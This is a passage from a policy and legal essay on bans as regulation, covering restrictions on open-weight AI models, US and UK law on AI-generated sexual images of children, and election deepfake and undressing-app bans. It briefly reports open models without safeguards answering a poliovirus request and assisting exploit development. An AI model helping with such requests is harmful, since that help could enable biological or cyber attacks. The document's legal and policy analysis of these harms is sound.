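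### What a ban can reach after publication

MacCarthy wants the government to ban any model that fails its assessment. The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks an American ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, since copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face and often run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law.

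| Where a state could act | What it can do | Who could still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | Refuse permission | People inside the company, or thieves who steal the weights |
| Domestic download sites | Order the file's removal | Anyone with a copy or access to a foreign site |
| Domestic cloud companies | Forbid them to run it | Anyone with enough hardware or a foreign cloud account |
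| Businesses | Fine them for using it | Businesses that hide their use, and those abroad |
| Private computers | Search them when there are grounds for suspicion | Nearly everyone who keeps quiet |

The effect of a ban on hosting open models depends partly on the size of the model. According to Webster, running the most capable open models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. A fraudster who needs one will probably have to rent servers, so the ban is a real obstacle. It hardly hinders someone running a smaller model on a good desktop computer, and it does not hinder a foreign military at all.

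MacCarthy compares the ban with gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. This supports the modest claim that a law can be useful without stopping everyone. But a gun owner has one fewer gun after the police seize one, while a copied file is easy to replace. Copyright, another of MacCarthy's examples, is a closer comparison, and decades of enforcement have made piracy less convenient without making it rare.

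How much harm a partial ban prevents depends on who causes the harm. Suppose a published model does 100 units of good and 200 units of harm a year. Casual offenders who use American websites and clouds cause 80 units of the harm, and organised groups with their own hardware or foreign accounts cause 120. A ban on hosting and business use might end 90% of the good, three-quarters of the casual harm and a tenth of the organised harm. It would prevent 60 + 12 = 72 units of harm but lose 90 units of good. The ban would therefore make things worse, even though the model does twice as much harm as good.

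The numbers are invented, but two changes would alter the result. If businesses can switch to an approved model that is nearly as good, they might lose only 15 units instead of 90, and the ban is clearly worthwhile. This is why MacCarthy's proposal, which would leave the models that passed, looks much better than a ban on all open-weight models. Refusing permission before publication would lose all 100 units of good but avert all 200 units of harm.

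The benefit of refusing permission lasts only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. If a foreign developer did so after six months, the refusal would have prevented 100 units of harm and 50 of good. If an equivalent was already available, the refusal would achieve nothing. Because Chinese models lead among open ones, an American licensing requirement would matter mainly for models well ahead of anything already published, and American companies generally keep those closed.

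MacCarthy accepts that the ban would not reach offshore hosts and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The United States could also require every developer to meet its safety rules before entering the American market. This could influence a Chinese company that hopes for American customers, but it would have less effect on one that expects Washington to exclude it anyway because of distillation.

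Even a six-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software before attackers have a comparable tool, as Anthropic's partners could with Mythos. The same delay would help much less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine or a new outbreak detection system usually takes longer than six months to put in place.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

Misuse of open-weight models is hard to count and to prevent because the developer has no logs of what people do with a downloaded model. When someone misuses a closed model, the company may find the conversation in its logs and publish a report. Higher reported misuse of closed models may therefore reflect only their developers' ability to detect it.

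A joint analysis by the American and British governments, which Webster cites, is among the better evidence on recent models. It rated the leading Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones at offensive hacking, which is reassuring for now. It also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of security flaws. An attacker who wanted K3's help might therefore not have needed to alter the model.

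MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's dangers. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model that had no safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test shows that the model would answer such a request, but not that an untrained person could have followed the answer, or that it went beyond what a biologist could find in the literature. Studies that compare people's work with and without a model are much better evidence on those questions.

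Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. Within days Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. An export control on the weights would have come too late to affect the Chinese researchers. If Meta had never published the weights, neither army could have downloaded them, though Meta could still have supplied the American one privately.

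Even experts who can examine a suspicious program may misjudge its purpose. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, a program that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who were studying how such attacks might work. The case supports premise 2 and is an example of the defensive research that a ban might end.

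Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, because a chat window shows only the answers. Hospitals and law firms can run an open model on their own computers without sending confidential records to an outside company. Security teams can use an open model when a closed one refuses a legitimate request, but attackers can also use one to get around refusals.

Users outside the United States and China have the most to lose if publication stops. An order like the one on Fable 5 could not take away a model that a university in Kenya had already downloaded. But the university might still have to rent foreign servers to run the largest models, and it would depend on the developer to keep publishing new ones, which is not guaranteed. Alibaba released the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service before it went back to publishing weights with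 Qwen 3.8.

### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment, but courts have not settled the question. In Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption exports, judges treated source code as speech. Programmers write source code in a language that other people can read, and Bernstein wanted to share his ideas with other specialists. The same reasoning may not apply to weights, because they are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks.

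One essay in the legal magazine Lawfare concludes that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights. Another takes nearly the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to count as "pure speech", though it concedes that the point is contestable. A third, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a middle position. It questions whether a chatbot's answer is a message from one person to another, because the developer may disagree with the answer or never have thought of it, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

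Whether publishing model weights counts as expression may depend on why someone publishes them. A researcher who posts an experimental model's weights alongside a paper is plausibly communicating a result to other scientists, while a company that posts a finished product for businesses to install looks more like a manufacturer. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines this boundary between the expressive and the functional. However, a rule based on the publisher's purpose would be hard to apply, since most releases serve both purposes and a company could easily publish a paper with its product.

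How a court classifies the publication of weights would determine how much the government has to prove. If it is not speech, the government needs little more than a rational reason for the law. If it is conduct with an expressive side, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more expression than necessary. If it is pure speech and the law restricts it for its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would protect that interest. Premise 5 would then be a legal requirement rather than a matter of good policy, and a law that knowingly covered many harmless models would be hard to defend.

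Licensing raises a further problem because it stops publication in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system and set strict procedures for any similar one. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway.

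These protections would remove one of the main attractions of a licence, which is that officials can refuse it when the evidence is inconclusive. They can do so in an ordinary licensing system because the applicant has to prove that the model is safe. Under the rules for films, the government would have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the developer could publish if it failed to. A short deadline would also limit testing. If careful tests for biological risk take three months and the law allows 30 days, officials will have to decide on weaker evidence or start testing while the model is still in training.

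American courts have sometimes accepted a deliberately broad restriction on speech for security reasons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist organisations, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations, partly because any help could free their resources for violence. But the law applied only to groups the government had designated, and people could still speak freely if they acted independently of those groups. A ban on publishing weights would stop a developer from giving the model to anyone, so the government would find it harder to defend.

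## Bans on AI-generated sexual images of children

In 1996 Congress passed a deliberately overbroad ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a child, partly because prosecutors might be unable to prove that the child was real. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2002, when making a convincing image by computer took a lot of money and skill. Anyone with a good home computer can now make one, and the government is again arguing in court that prosecutors might be unable to prove that a child is real.

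The cases turn on the difference between images of real children and virtual images, which people make without using a real child.

### Why images of real children have no protection

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene films at home.

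Images of real children fall under a separate rule. New York made it a crime to sell them whether or not they were obscene, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces a later opinion that summarises the Court's reasons. The images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, and their circulation harms the child again. Sales give people a motive to abuse more children, and the images have hardly any value.

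New York's highest court had struck down the law as overinclusive because it also covered medical books and educational material. In *Ferber*, the Supreme Court tolerated some overbreadth because it thought such cases were too few to matter. It added that an artist who needed a scene of this kind could lawfully use an adult who looked younger.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people for possessing sexual images of children, even at home. The Court had protected private possession of obscene films in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), but Georgia had wanted to protect viewers' minds, whereas Ohio wanted to protect children by destroying the market for images of their abuse.

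### The 1996 ban and the Supreme Court's answer

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 covered any image, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexual conduct. Congress had several reasons, including a belief that such images encourage offenders and a concern about proof. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003), a report on a later bill, the committee found in 1996 that people could alter photographs until prosecutors could no longer identify the child or prove that the child was real.

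An adult-entertainment trade association challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court held the "appears to be" wording unconstitutional in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). *Ferber* did not apply, because a virtual image does not record the abuse of a child. The Act also covered young-looking adult actors and made no exception for serious works, so it could have applied to a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* quotes the Court's remark that teenage sexuality has been a theme in art and literature "throughout the ages".

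The government had defended the ban on virtual images with four arguments.

| Government's argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Offenders use the images to persuade children to take part in sexual acts | The state cannot ban material for adults because a child might see it |
| The images encourage offenders to abuse children | The government had shown only a remote connection |
| A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images | If the two were interchangeable, virtual images would replace real ones, since few people would risk prosecution by abusing a child |
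| Prosecutors cannot easily prove that an image shows a real child | The state may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech" |

The last of these is almost exactly the argument for a deliberately overbroad rule. The Court did not deny that prosecutors might have trouble telling the images apart, but it held that this difficulty did not justify punishing people whose images were lawful. Better evidence for premise 2 would therefore not have saved the Act.

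Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought that technology might one day make it impossible to enforce the laws against real abuse images, and that the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images too. In 2002 the government could not name any defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that the images were computer-generated. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would already have upheld the ban on computer-made images that were virtually indistinguishable from real ones, while striking down the part that covered young-looking adults.

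### The PROTECT Act shifts the burden of proof

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. It banned computer images that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from images of a real child, but let defendants avoid conviction by proving that nobody had used a real child to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* notes that the ban again covered some virtual images that are not obscene. The Act also created an offence for obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists.

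Under a law limited to real children, a defendant goes free if neither side can show where a realistic image came from. The PROTECT Act reverses that result. The Senate Judiciary Committee justified the change by arguing that whoever creates or receives an image is better placed to know its origin than a prosecutor who finds it later.

This argument is good for people who generate images, because they may still have the prompts and settings, but much weaker for people who download them, who may be able to learn no more from the file than the police can. The Supreme Court raised this difficulty in 2002, when it doubted that the government could make defendants prove that their speech was lawful. *Virtual Internet Pornography*, a law review article, argues that the 2003 defence is unconstitutional for the same reason. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that question.

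A bill in the House of Representatives would abolish the defence, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The remaining ban on realistic virtual images would be similar to the one the Court struck down, but without the part about young-looking adults.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, for apparently sending AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he made hundreds of images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can download and alter.

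Prosecutors charged him under the obscenity part of the PROTECT Act with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and also with transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen. They conceded that none of the images showed a real child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* and kept the other three.

The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the appeals court unanimously agreed with the trial judge. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines. The court replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. It also found nothing in *Stanley* that limited the decision to films of adults, since the decision depended on the privacy of the home.

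The government then offered the same four justifications as in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the appeals court found that the government had only repeated its earlier arguments. Lower courts had to follow the 2002 decision whether or not they agreed with it.

| Material | Making or sharing it | Possessing it at home |
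|---|---|---|
| Images of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Innocent pictures of a real child, altered to look sexual | Crime | Crime |
| Obscene virtual images | Crime | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Realistic virtual images that are not obscene | Crime under the PROTECT Act, subject to the defence and to doubts about whether the ban is valid | The same |

The protection is very narrow. In *United States v. Yener*, which a Florida court decided in January 2026, police had found AI-generated images on a phone the defendant was carrying in a diner and others in a storage unit. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that the judge accepted the trial court's reasoning in *Anderegg* but let the possession charge proceed because neither place was the defendant's home.

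People who have an AI-generated image at home have usually either made it or received it, and the obscenity statute covers both acts. The ruling mainly helps people whom prosecutors can't connect to either one. It would help many more if a court extended *Stanley* to making an image at home for private use. The trial judge refused to do that, and the appeals court did not have to decide the question.

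Judge John Lee, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance when a suitable case arises, and Judge Joshua Kolar joined him. They noted that AI-generated images are now virtually indistinguishable from real ones, as O'Connor and Thomas had foreseen, and that offenders may disguise real abuse images as computer-made. They also worried that training generators on real abuse images might give people a new reason to want such images. But they acknowledged that the record in *Anderegg* was too limited to settle these questions.

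The child-protection group PACT wants the Supreme Court to revisit its "dial-up-era jurisprudence" (*Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, 2026). Calvert also calls on the Court to clarify the law (*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, 2026). The ordinary deadline for petitioning the Court was 23 November, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. No petition or request for rehearing was publicly known in early December.

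### The proof argument, premise by premise

Since the government conceded that Anderegg's images were virtual, nobody in the case had to distinguish them from images of real children. The government was worried about other defendants who have images of real children and say that a computer made them.

Premise 1, that the class does more harm than good, is easy to accept if the class includes every realistic sexual image of a child. Images of real abuse do so much harm that the premise would hold even if they were a small share of the class. Harm from virtual images alone is harder to show. The appeals court's review of the research, reported by Law.co, was inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people convicted of possessing child abuse images had also engaged in aggravating conduct. But the commission had written in 2012 that most research did not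 find that viewing the images, without other risk factors, caused people to commit sex offences. Neither finding isolates the effect of virtual images.

Some evidence from the months after the 2002 decision supports premise 2, that enforcers can't pick out the harmful cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites one defendant who won an acquittal on a set of images and two who withdrew guilty pleas with judges' permission. Prosecutors around the country also told NCMEC that they would drop cases unless it could identify the children. The committee writes that they dropped many but gives no number.

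Yet the committee also found that entirely virtual images were prohibitively expensive and would remain so for the foreseeable future. In 2003, then, nearly every realistic image did show a real child, and the doubt arose mostly because defence lawyers could suggest a possibility that hardly ever occurred. Cheap generators have made that suggestion much more believable, which strengthens premise 2, but they have also increased the number of people whom a broad ban would punish for images that involved no child.

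The plausibility of the suggestion that a defendant's images are virtual depends on the collection. Suppose half of all realistic images in circulation were virtual. If someone had downloaded ten at random, the chance that all ten were virtual would be about one in a thousand. But if someone generates images at home, all ten may well be virtual, so a jury can't use the general proportion to decide whether the images on one laptop are virtual.

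Prosecutors can also often show that an image is real by matching it to a known case. NCMEC and technology companies keep digital fingerprints, called hashes, of abuse images that investigators have already catalogued, and some kinds of hash still match after someone resizes the picture or adds a filter. Neither a new photograph of an unidentified child nor a new AI image will have a match, and detectors may not be able to tell them apart. The best detector in Yu and colleagues' test of ordinary pictures missed 40% of the AI images. Researchers can't easily repeat that test on abuse images, because American law makes no exception for research.

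A jury can usually tell from the picture whether it looks like a real child, so the part of premise 3 about checking whether a picture belongs to the class is fairly secure. Finding the picture is harder. The National Association of Attorneys General points out that the tip line depends on companies examining their own servers, while someone who runs a downloaded model at home sends nothing to any company. Police found Anderegg because he allegedly used Instagram, and a ban on home possession would not have revealed him any sooner.

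For premise 4, the relevant benefit is the number of people with real abuse images who would escape conviction under a narrower law. Nobody has estimated that number. Obscene virtual images have, by definition, no serious artistic or scientific value, so banning them would lose much less than the Court feared in 2002. Critics can still object that the state would be punishing people for what they look at alone. The Court also suggested that virtual images might replace real ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in 2003 that no evidence showed cheap virtual images would reduce abuse. That was true, but the committee also had no evidence that they wouldn't, because cheap virtual images did not yet exist.

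Premise 5, that no narrower rule would do as well, is the weakest part of the government's case about home possession. Prosecutors can already charge people with making, receiving or sharing obscene virtual images, and they can use the burden-shifting rule when an image might be real. In 2024, before the courts ruled on *Anderegg*, a Justice Department official said that federal obscenity law covers obscene AI-generated material even if no child is identifiable, and that "we have the federal criminal tools that we need" (Communications Daily, 2024). The official may have been including the home possession charge, but it is only one of several such tools.

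### What investigators have counted

NCMEC received about 36.2 million reports in 2023 and linked roughly 4,700 of them to generative AI. By 2025 the number of AI-linked reports had reached 400,000, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, and NCMEC considered more than 182,000 of them actionable.

These figures do not show how many realistic virtual images police have to examine, because they include people who typed a request for such images, uploaded known abuse images to a chatbot, or altered pictures of real children. Some of the growth reflects more diligent reporting. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many tips in one period of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier.

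NCMEC says that even images of children who don't exist take up investigators' time and make real victims harder to find. This is very plausible, since time spent searching for an invented child can't be spent searching for a real one. But the judges in *Anderegg* cited testimony and general statements, not figures on hours lost or children found late.

A broader ban would not save much of this time, because an officer who can prosecute without knowing whether the child is real still has to find out whether there is a child to rescue. Better reports might help more. Stanford researchers, whose work NCJA describes, recommended changing the tip line so that police can see which reports involve AI, and making sure companies fill in the forms completely.

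Researchers have documented real abuse images in training data. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* discusses David Thiel's report on a major dataset, and the judges cited a finding that such a dataset contained hundreds of these images, so some generators learned partly from real abuse. But developers had collected the dataset in bulk from the web, so the images' presence doesn't show that demand for AI images leads anyone to abuse more children. The link to *Osborne* would be much stronger if offenders were seeking out new abuse images to train their own models.

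### The British ban

The United Kingdom has a rule like the one O'Connor preferred. In 1994 Parliament extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists, and possession at home is a crime.

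British prosecutors therefore avoid the problem that worried Congress, because a defendant gains nothing by claiming that a computer made the picture. The ban doesn't make rescues easier, though, since police still have to work out which images show children in danger. A simple comparison with the United States can't show whether the ban reduces abuse, because the two countries differ in policing and reporting, and the images cross borders.

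The countries differ more in how they let a government respond to the verification problem than in their beliefs about it. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, but they can't strike it down, and European human rights law permits proportionate limits on expression. In the United States, the 2002 decision prevents the government from banning lawful images on the ground that it is hard to prove which images show real children, unless the Supreme Court takes up Thomas's reservation.

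The British ban is narrower than the American one of 1996 in that a real photograph of an adult actor who looks young does not count as an indecent photograph of a child, so most of the films that concerned the Supreme Court would fall outside it. It is broader in that an image need only be indecent, a lower standard than obscenity, and artistic merit is not a defence in itself.

That standard has caused trouble for art. In 2001 police warned the Saatchi Gallery in London about Tierney Gearon's photographs of her own children, though prosecutors decided not to bring charges. The children were real, so requiring prosecutors to prove that they existed would not have helped the gallery. A country could ignore an image's origin, as Britain does, and still protect more expression by banning only obscene images or exempting serious works.

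Parliament has since also made it an offence to make, possess or supply a program made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children, with an allowance for authorised testing. The government introduced the measure in its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025. It is more precise than a ban on image generators would be, since it does not cover general-purpose models. Wyoming similarly criminalises developing AI systems designed for this purpose, and Texas punishes people who use a child's image to train AI to produce such material.

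A tool offence can reach someone who distributes a specialised model before anyone has used it, but it again raises the question of what the model is for. The purpose of a model trained on abuse images is largely clear, whereas an add-on that improves nude figures in general could also serve lawful adult pornography. Childlight (2025), a child-protection research institute, also warns that rules on training would miss advanced models that can produce realistic abuse images without special training. The tool offence may not apply to such a model, and prosecutors would then have to rely on the ban on the images themselves.

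## Bans on election deepfakes, undressing apps and AI-written work

South Korea forbids campaigners to use realistic AI-made video, images or sound in the 90 days before an election, whether or not the material deceives anyone. Its legislators accepted much the same argument about the difficulty of proof that the US Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. Other governments and private bodies have since applied that argument to undressing apps and AI-written work.

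### South Korea's 90-day ban

Article 82-8 of South Korea's election law covers AI-made material that people would struggle to tell from a real recording. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $35,000), according to 楊 (2026), in *涉Deepfake介選案 韓國警方突襲搜索慶尚南道廳*. In the 90 days before a vote, labelling a clip as AI-made is no defence. In the 2022 presidential campaign, before the ban, Yoon Suk Yeol's team used an openly artificial copy of him to answer voters' questions, which would now be illegal during that period.

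Officials don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead voters or succeeded, and proving either would be very hard in the last days of a campaign. They still have to show that AI made the clip and that someone used it to campaign. The government developed its own detection model for the local elections of June 2026, but 楊 relays a warning that such tools work poorly when people deliberately lower a clip's quality or re-edit it.

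The National Election Commission recorded 388 violations around the 2024 parliamentary election and about 10,500 around the presidential election of June 2025. It requested deletion in most cases. Generators became cheaper and monitoring became closer between the two votes, so the increase doesn't show whether the ban deters people. For the 2026 elections, police, prosecutors and the commission set up a task force of 596 people. The Korea Daily's *Election Law Violations* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted 1,947 people, including 138 winning candidates. That total covers election offences of every kind, so it doesn't show how many cases involved deepfakes.

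In one case, police searched the offices of South Gyeongsang province on 9 June, six days after the vote, over an allegation that provincial officials had made and spread a deepfake attacking the governor's opponent. If the allegation is true, the ban did not stop the video from reaching voters. Those responsible could also be punished without the ban, because South Korean law already prohibits civil servants from engaging in political activity that could influence an election.

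### Brazil narrows its ban in mid-campaign

In 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which both writes and applies election rules, banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. Campaigns may use AI in other ways if they disclose it, as DW's *Eleições* (2026) explains.

The court had to decide how far the ban went after the Liberal Party, at its 2026 convention, showed an AI-made video of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio for president. A rival federation that includes President Lula's Workers' Party asked the court to act. The judges considered a broad prohibition in August, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE debate proibição ampla de deepfakes durante campanhas eleitorais* (2026). The newspaper's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reports that more than 50 other cases could depend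 on the decision.

On 1 September the court rejected the request by four votes to three. It ruled that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and that the ban applies only to campaign propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). Judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who was in the minority on both points, had argued in June for preventive measures against deepfakes, as Coutinho (2026) reports in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*.

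The realism test narrows the ban and is easy to apply, because a judge can see from the clip itself that it is a cartoon. The propaganda test is harder to apply. The court held that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning, and that judges should consider the content, language, audience and context. A party might therefore show a deepfake at its own event and leave its supporters to share the recording.

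Many people ignored the rules. The fact-checking agency Lupa examined 920 election posts that used AI, from 40 days of the campaign, and classed 554 as deepfakes, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição*. Only 371 of the 920 posts disclosed the use of AI. Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) reports that ordinary users posted a large share of them. A rule aimed at campaigns has less influence on people who have no candidacy to lose. Lupa counted only the posts it found, though, and nobody knows how many there would have been without a ban.

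Some people used AI to invent voters instead of imitating politicians. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok e põem em xeque*, describes AI-made voters who announced their choice for president in videos with 7.4 million views. The definition the court adopted a week later includes fictional people, so this workaround may not be legal, but a court still has to decide whether each video is propaganda.

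Brazilian judges enforce the rules. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports on a study that found 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020. In October the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended posts after Lula's campaign complained about 32 profiles (Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula*, 2026). A presidential campaign can pay people to look for such posts and lawyers to file complaints, but a little-known candidate for Congress may not notice a deepfake until after the vote.

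### Did precision save the American laws?

California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, looked much more precise. It covered only realistic false depictions that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and it exempted labeled satire. It applied only to people who distributed the material knowingly and "with malice", usually in the 120 days before an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

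Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued on the day Newsom signed the law. The malice requirement did not protect him, because the law defined malice as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth, and a parodist always knows that the content is false.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). In his final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But he found that the state had not used the least restrictive means. The law required only a likelihood of harm, and almost anyone who received a clip could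 sue over it.

The satire exception did not help either, because the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez concluded that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A clip of a candidate calling for open borders might offend some voters and attract others, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the candidate. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's video.

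Mendez barred California from enforcing AB 2839, but only against the people who had sued. He also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, that would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed in September 2025. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers, lists briefs from early 2026.

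Judge Shanlyn Park also struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. It punished people who recklessly disregarded the risk that a deceptive clip would harm a candidate or change votes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. The state's expert agreed that teaching voters to recognise deepfakes would help, but objected that it would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that, under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". At least for political speech, a state therefore cannot justify a ban by its lower enforcement costs, which are Glaeser and Shleifer's main reason for preferring bans.

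| Rule | What an enforcer has to show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A realistic AI-made clip, used to campaign within 90 days of a vote | In force |
| Brazil | A realistic AI-made clip, used as campaign propaganda | In force, narrowed in September |
| California AB 2839 | A realistic false clip, spread with malice and likely to harm a candidate or confidence in an election | Blocked for those who sued |
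| Hawaii Act 191 | A realistic false advertisement, spread in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate or to voting | Struck down |
| Minnesota | A deepfake meant to influence an election | In force during a lawsuit |

In February a federal appeals court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The court also held that a political commentator who had joined the suit lacked standing (Moreno, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether the law violates the First Amendment.

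Courts rejected the California and Hawaii laws despite their precision, but that precision was misplaced, because both laws depended on a prediction about how voters would react, which no official can verify. A ban like South Korea's would have avoided this fault. It would also have met Mendez's objection that California punished only hostile deepfakes, since it would have treated flattering ones the same way. But it would have covered even more lawful speech, so an American court would almost certainly have rejected it too.

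Mendez suggested several narrower laws, including one limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote. An official can check such a statement against the election calendar in minutes. Such a law would cover a robocall like the one that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, if the call misstated how voting worked. The Federal Communications Commission used existing law to fine the consultant behind that robocall $6 million for disguising the caller's number.

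This would leave a serious gap. If a fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery appears the night before a vote, the candidate can sue for defamation, but the judgment will come long after the election. Mendez and Park thought fact-checking and education could help, though the experts before them disagreed about how well these work against a clip that spreads quickly. The rulings establish that the states hadn't justified their bans under American law, but they leave open whether the alternatives would protect an election equally well, which is the question in premise 5.

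### From sharing an image to supplying the tool

An undressing app, or "nudify" app, turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Early laws mostly punished people who shared the result. In England and Wales, for instance, sharing such an image without the person's consent has been an offence since January 2024.

Laws of this kind do not protect people whose images stay on someone's computer. In 2025 CNBC reported that a Minnesota man had used an undressing site to make sexual images of more than 80 women he knew. No evidence emerged that he had shared them, so he had apparently broken no law. Legislators can make it a crime to create such images, as Britain did with an offence that took effect in February 2026. But the police can seldom discover what someone makes at home, and the women in Minnesota learned of the images only because the man's wife found them.

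An undressing app is much easier to find than the images it produces. It needs a website, advertisements and a way to take payments, so an investigator can identify it without searching anyone's phone. Banning the app also means that nobody has to establish consent for each picture. The operator receives a photograph and a payment, and neither shows whether the woman in the photograph agreed.

A ban on undressing apps prevents very little lawful use. An adult might want to undress a photograph of themselves, or of a partner who has agreed, but there are other ways to make a nude picture of a willing person. The ban therefore resembles the rule against knives in aircraft cabins, as long as it applies only to tools that have hardly any other purpose.

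The British government announced in December 2025 that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to create or supply undressing tools. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add a similar ban to the EU's AI Act, with an exception for systems that have effective safeguards. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May on a version intended to apply from 2 December.

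American states have used civil penalties. A Minnesota bill introduced in 2025 set a penalty of up to $500,000 each time an operator unlawfully let someone use an undressing tool. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, also covers companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what it does. Such a law can work even if the operator is anonymous and abroad, because the site may depend on an American company for hosting or payments.

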